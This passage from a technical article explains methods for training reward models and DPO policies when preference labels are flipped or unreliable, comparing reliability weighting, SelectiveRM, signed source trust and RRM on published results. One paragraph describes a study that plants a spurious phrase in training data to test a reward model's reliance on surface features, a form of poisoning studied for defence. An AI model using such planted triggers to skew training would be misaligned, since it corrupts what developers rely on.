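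Training starts with ordinary DPO, then alternates between updating the label weights and updating the policy. To update the weights, the method divides each gap by the typical spread of gaps in the dataset. In the team's language-model experiment, the first update reduced a label's weight only if the gap against it exceeded 0.85 spreads. If the spread is 1, the mistaken Zuma label gets a weight of 0.66 on that update, which reduces its push from 0.88 to 0.09. A correct label with a gap of 2 in its favour keeps its ordinary push of 0.12.

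No method can find every wrong label this way. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true gap d, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misclassify a single label with probability

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator prefers the response with the lower reward 12% of the time when the reward gap is 2, and 27% of the time when it is 1. When the gap is small, a real minority preference looks the same as a labeling mistake. Identifying every mistakenly flipped label among n labels requires reward gaps at least on the order of log n, which is about 11.5 for 100,000 pairs.

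The team tested the method in simulations where the true preferences followed a linear formula and between 10% and 40% of labels were flipped at random. The average relative error in the estimated formula was 0.381, compared with 0.632 for ordinary training and 0.406 for the unbiased loss. The noise-aware loss, which dates from a 1988 statistics paper, reached 0.385 on its own, so adding individual weights barely reduced the error. When no labels were flipped, the weights cut the error of the noise-aware loss from 0.311 to 0.178, but ordinary training did slightly better, at 0.162. The researchers tuned every method on clean validation data, which a developer would have to collect.

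The language-model test used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with three runs per flip rate. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model compared the trained policies' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. The softened and unbiased losses were given the true flip rate. PLC-DPO, another recent method, treats each pair as a blend of correctly labelled, flipped and tied cases.

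| Method | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Softened labels | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Unbiased loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The softened labels did worse than no correction, as the second round of shrinkage would suggest. The two methods that adjust individual pairs performed well at every flip rate, but may not have done so by identifying the flipped labels. Reliability-Weighted DPO reduced the weight of only about 30% of the flipped labels, along with 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO did equally well, although its corrections were no more likely than chance to fall on flipped pairs. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels were flipped. They may help mainly by keeping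 the policy from fitting any label too closely.

Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the true preferences in a linear model if the initial fit points in roughly the right direction, but they acknowledge that the proof does not cover the settings they used for the language model.

### Leaving labels out during training

A developer can also drop suspect labels during training. Unlike cleaning the data beforehand, this lets a dropped label return if the model's predictions change. Pan and colleagues built their optimal-transport method, SelectiveRM, on this idea. It uses labels on single responses, such as "harmful" or "harmless".

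Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to match one set of items to another. SelectiveRM matches recorded labels to the model's predictions, and the cost of matching label i to prediction j is

C(i, j) = ‖z(i) − z(j)‖² + ℓ(label i, prediction j).

Here z is a fixed numerical representation of the prompt and response, and ℓ is the loss between a predicted value and a label. The penalty for a match is small if the texts are similar and the label agrees with the prediction. Ordinary optimal transport has to match everything, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ of the total and trains the model on those matches.

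Suppose one of ten responses is a cake recipe that someone has labelled harmful. That label is a poor match for the model's prediction for a recipe, because the model predicts "harmless", and a poor match for a response about explosives, because the texts differ. If κ is 0.9, the optimal plan is likely to leave the label out.

Pan and colleagues flipped labels in three training sets and kept the test labels unchanged. They trained a small network on representations from the FsfairX reward model. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the test sets and includes two partial versions of SelectiveRM. ILDE, which estimates a distribution over each example's possible labels, was the strongest of the 15 other noise-tolerant methods tested.

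| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM, matching every label | 0.067 | 0.116 | 0.072 |
| SelectiveRM, ignoring text similarity | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Most of the improvement comes from leaving labels out, and comparing the texts adds a little more. The method also cut the error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 24% to 30% with six Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. These results matter because FsfairX had been trained on UltraFeedback with its original labels, so its representations may already have contained some of the information that the label flips were meant to remove.

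But mean squared error isn't the ideal measure for a reward model. It also penalises the shrinkage in predictions that random label flips cause, so some of the gain may come from more confident predictions that don't change which response scores higher. The small improvement in policies described earlier suggests that greater confidence doesn't explain all of the gain.

The best κ was roughly one minus the flip rate, so this method also needs an estimate of the noise. A developer who accepted Cleanlab's figure of 39% for HH-RLHF would set κ to 0.61, and would lose many correct labels if the true rate is nearer 25%. Pan and colleagues also assume that correct labels are more consistent with similar examples than wrong ones are. If annotators reliably favour longer responses, their mistakes will also be consistent, and SelectiveRM would tend to keep them.

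### Trust in a whole source

In a preference mixture, the developer usually knows which source each label came from. Labels from one source often share the same faults, so it is easier to estimate the reliability of a source than of a single label. One approach gives source k a probability q of reporting the choice that the shared scores imply:

P(A preferred to B) = q σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − q) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

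This is the noise-aware formula with a separate flip rate for each source. The alternative is to multiply the reward gap by a trust value α:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α (r(A) − r(B))).

The two formulas describe different kinds of unreliability. With q = 0.8, a source gets about 20% of even the most obvious pairs wrong, like an annotator who sometimes clicks without reading. With α = 0.5, a source makes many mistakes on close pairs but few on obvious ones. In the earlier example, HelpSteer's labels implied a gap of 1.74 and HH-RLHF's labels implied a gap of 0.80 for the same true difference. Giving HH-RLHF a trust value of 0.46 relative to HelpSteer would account for this, so the reward model could learn one gap for both.

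In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) allow a source's trust value, α, to be negative, so that the method reverses the labels of a source that is consistently wrong. They developed it for simulated robots and animals, where each "expert" compares two trajectories (recordings of behaviour). The method learns the trust values and a shared reward model together, rescales the trust values so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1, and gives sources with trust near zero less weight in training the reward model.

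In the main tests, three of four simulated experts were reliable and the fourth preferred the worse trajectory. No two experts judged the same pair, so a majority vote was impossible. On a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, agents trained with signed trust succeeded about 85% of the time. Agents trained with RIME, a method that filters suspect comparisons one by one, succeeded about half as often, and those trained the ordinary way almost never did. On a running task, agents trained with signed trust reached a return of about 800, compared with 570 or less for the alternatives. The advantage of signed trust was smaller when the fourth expert answered at random, because random labels contain no information about which trajectory is better.

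Hosseini and colleagues also compared the two formulas on a walking task with two reliable experts, two random ones and one adversary. The version with q reached a return of about 850 and became unstable late in training, while the full method with α stayed at about 950. The simulated experts' choices depended on the size of the reward gap, as the α formula assumes, which may have favoured that formula.

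These results don't transfer easily to preference mixtures, because sources that are wrong about everything are rare. When the researchers made the fourth expert reverse its choices only some of the time, the trust value it was assigned settled near zero or slightly above, so the method mostly ignored its choices. A source that is excellent on code and poor on medical advice could be discounted on both. In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun similarly object to any single reliability value that applies in every context.

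Sources with different standards are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, source A's judges prefer the detailed answer 80% of the time, and source B's judges prefer it 30% of the time. If the reward model adopts A's standard, the value of α that best fits B's labels is −0.61. The method would then treat a legitimate preference for brevity as sabotage and count it as evidence that the detailed answer is better. Hosseini and colleagues warn that negative trust makes sense only if everyone shares the same underlying goal.

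### Reversed rewards fit the labels equally well

Methods that estimate rewards and reliability together have a further difficulty. Reversing every reward gap and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged:

σ(α (r(A) − r(B))) = σ((−α)(r(B) − r(A))).

If a trusted source prefers the Ramaphosa answer to the Zuma answer, the labels fit two models equally well: one that scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points higher and gives the source a trust of 1, and one that scores the Zuma answer 2 points higher and gives the source a trust of −1. More labels don't help, because both models predict the same choices. Weights on individual comparisons have the same symmetry, with w replaced by 1 − w. Reliability-Weighted DPO favours the intended model by starting from ordinary DPO and penalising low weights.

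*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* also depends on its starting point. Training begins with equal trust in every source and every reward gap at zero, so the first step is ordinary Bradley-Terry training, and the majority of labels determines its direction. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues ran simulations with four experts who each judged 256 pairs. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed in the right direction in 200 runs.

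| Experts | Gaps start at zero | Gaps start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts and every possible combination of types, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. When adversaries were in the majority, it learned to treat the reliable experts as unreliable. The starting point therefore settles an otherwise unanswerable question by majority vote.

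The scale of the trust values is uncertain too. A reward gap of 2 with a trust of 0.5 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with a trust of 1. Fixing the largest trust value sets the scale if the sources are linked by pairs that more than one of them has judged. Hosseini and colleagues prove their main identification result under that condition, but their robot experiments didn't meet it, and most preference mixtures don't either. Without shared pairs, a source with unreliable judges can look the same as one whose responses are close in quality. A shared reward model helps connect the sources, but only to the extent that what it learns from one source applies to another.

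*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets reliability depend on context, such as an annotator's age or background. It resolves the ambiguity by assuming that one part of the formula is known in advance and is not zero everywhere, which fixes the direction and scale. However, the algorithm must also start fairly close to the true values. The weak link between background and consistency in PluriHarms also suggests that demographic details may not predict reliability well.

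A gold set of pairs with verified labels is a more direct solution. Even 20 such pairs would usually reveal a reversed reward model, since one that should be 90% accurate would score about 10%. Estimating each source's flip rate takes more pairs. With 100 verified pairs from a source and a true flip rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 4 percentage points. If people verify some pairs from every source by the same standard, those pairs also provide a common basis for comparing the sources.

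### Training against misleading surface features

Even correct labels can teach a reward model to rely on surface features such as length. In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues address this by adding artificial pairs to the training data. They combine each prompt's own two responses with the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts, which gives six candidate responses and 14 new pairs per prompt.

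In eight of these pairs, one response answers the prompt, the other answers a different prompt, and the on-topic response is labeled the winner. For example, if the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is, "Cyril Ramaphosa" beats a long, well-formatted guide to studying borrowed from another prompt. "Jacob Zuma" would also beat it, despite being wrong. In the other six pairs, both responses are off topic and the label is a tie. The model can't predict the winner in these pairs from length or formatting, so it has to use the prompt.

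Most of the new pairs are too easy to be useful. The researchers took a random half and kept the pairs for which an ordinary model's predicted probability differed from the intended one by at least 0.2. Adding the roughly 700,000 original pairs from Preference 700K brought the total to 2.4 million. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that reads both responses and predicts the winner.

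The RewardBench average rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy increased from 51.5% to 65.6% on Chat Hard and from 78.5% to 83.9% on Safety, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on Reasoning. When the model picked the best of 64 responses, the average length of the chosen responses fell from 2,992 characters to 1,770, and their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The tied pairs contributed little, since leaving them out lowered the length-adjusted win rate of a DPO policy only from 52.5% to 51.7%.

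Liu and colleagues also planted a misleading feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the chosen responses in the training data. They added the same words to some candidates in a best-of-N test. The ordinary model selected candidates with these words more often than the model trained on the artificial pairs did.

The paper presents a proof that the artificial pairs remove the influence of such features, but that conclusion is too strong. A model could learn to prefer the on-topic response and, when both are on topic, the longer one. That rule fits every artificial pair but still relies on length in the original pairs. The method also keeps every original label. If an annotator wrongly chose the Zuma answer, the artificial pairs only teach the model that both answers are better than advice about studying.

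### Why the ordinary loss did best in Skywork's test

The best-known evidence for keeping the ordinary loss comes from the 2024 Skywork project, in which Liu and colleagues trained their 27-billion-parameter model on the 80,000 curated pairs with eight different losses.

| Loss | What it does | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Ordinary loss | 93.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | Divides every gap by a constant | 93.7% |
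| Focal | Gives more weight to pairs with small or negative gaps | 93.6% |
| Focal with penalty | Reduces the weight only of pairs ranked correctly | 93.4% |
| Hinge | Stops pushing once the gap reaches a set margin | 93.3% |
| Tempered logarithm | Limits the loss on any one pair | 92.9% |
| Margin mean squared error | Pulls every gap towards the same value | 92.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Classifies each response separately as good or bad | 87.6% |

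Most of these differences are too small to interpret. Dividing every gap by a constant changes the scale of the scores but shouldn't change the best ranking, yet that version scored 1.5 points lower on Chat than the ordinary loss. The top five losses are within half a point of one another, about the standard error of a single score. Only cross-entropy is clearly worse, probably because whether a response was "chosen" depends on the response it was compared with.

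The test also provides little evidence about noisy data, because Liu and colleagues chose the variants to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses. None of the variants estimates a flip rate or the reliability of a source, and some would make wrong labels more harmful. For example, focal loss with a typical exponent of 2 multiplies the ordinary loss by 0.78 on the mistaken Zuma label and by 0.014 on a correct label with the same gap.

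The tempered logarithm is the exception. With its parameter t set to −1, for example, the Zuma label affects the model with a strength of 0.01 and a correct label with 0.09. This loss should resist wrong labels well, but it scored 0.9 points below the ordinary one. That is unsurprising on curated data, because the team had already removed many doubtful pairs, and a loss that gives little weight to labels that contradict the model also gives little weight to correct labels on pairs the model has yet to learn.

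For a fairer comparison, a developer could train several reward models with each loss (ordinary, noise-aware and source-specific) on an uncurated mixture such as Preference 700K, then score them on a gold set. By also flipping a known share of labels in some sources, the developer could find the level of noise, if any, at which the more complicated losses become worth using.
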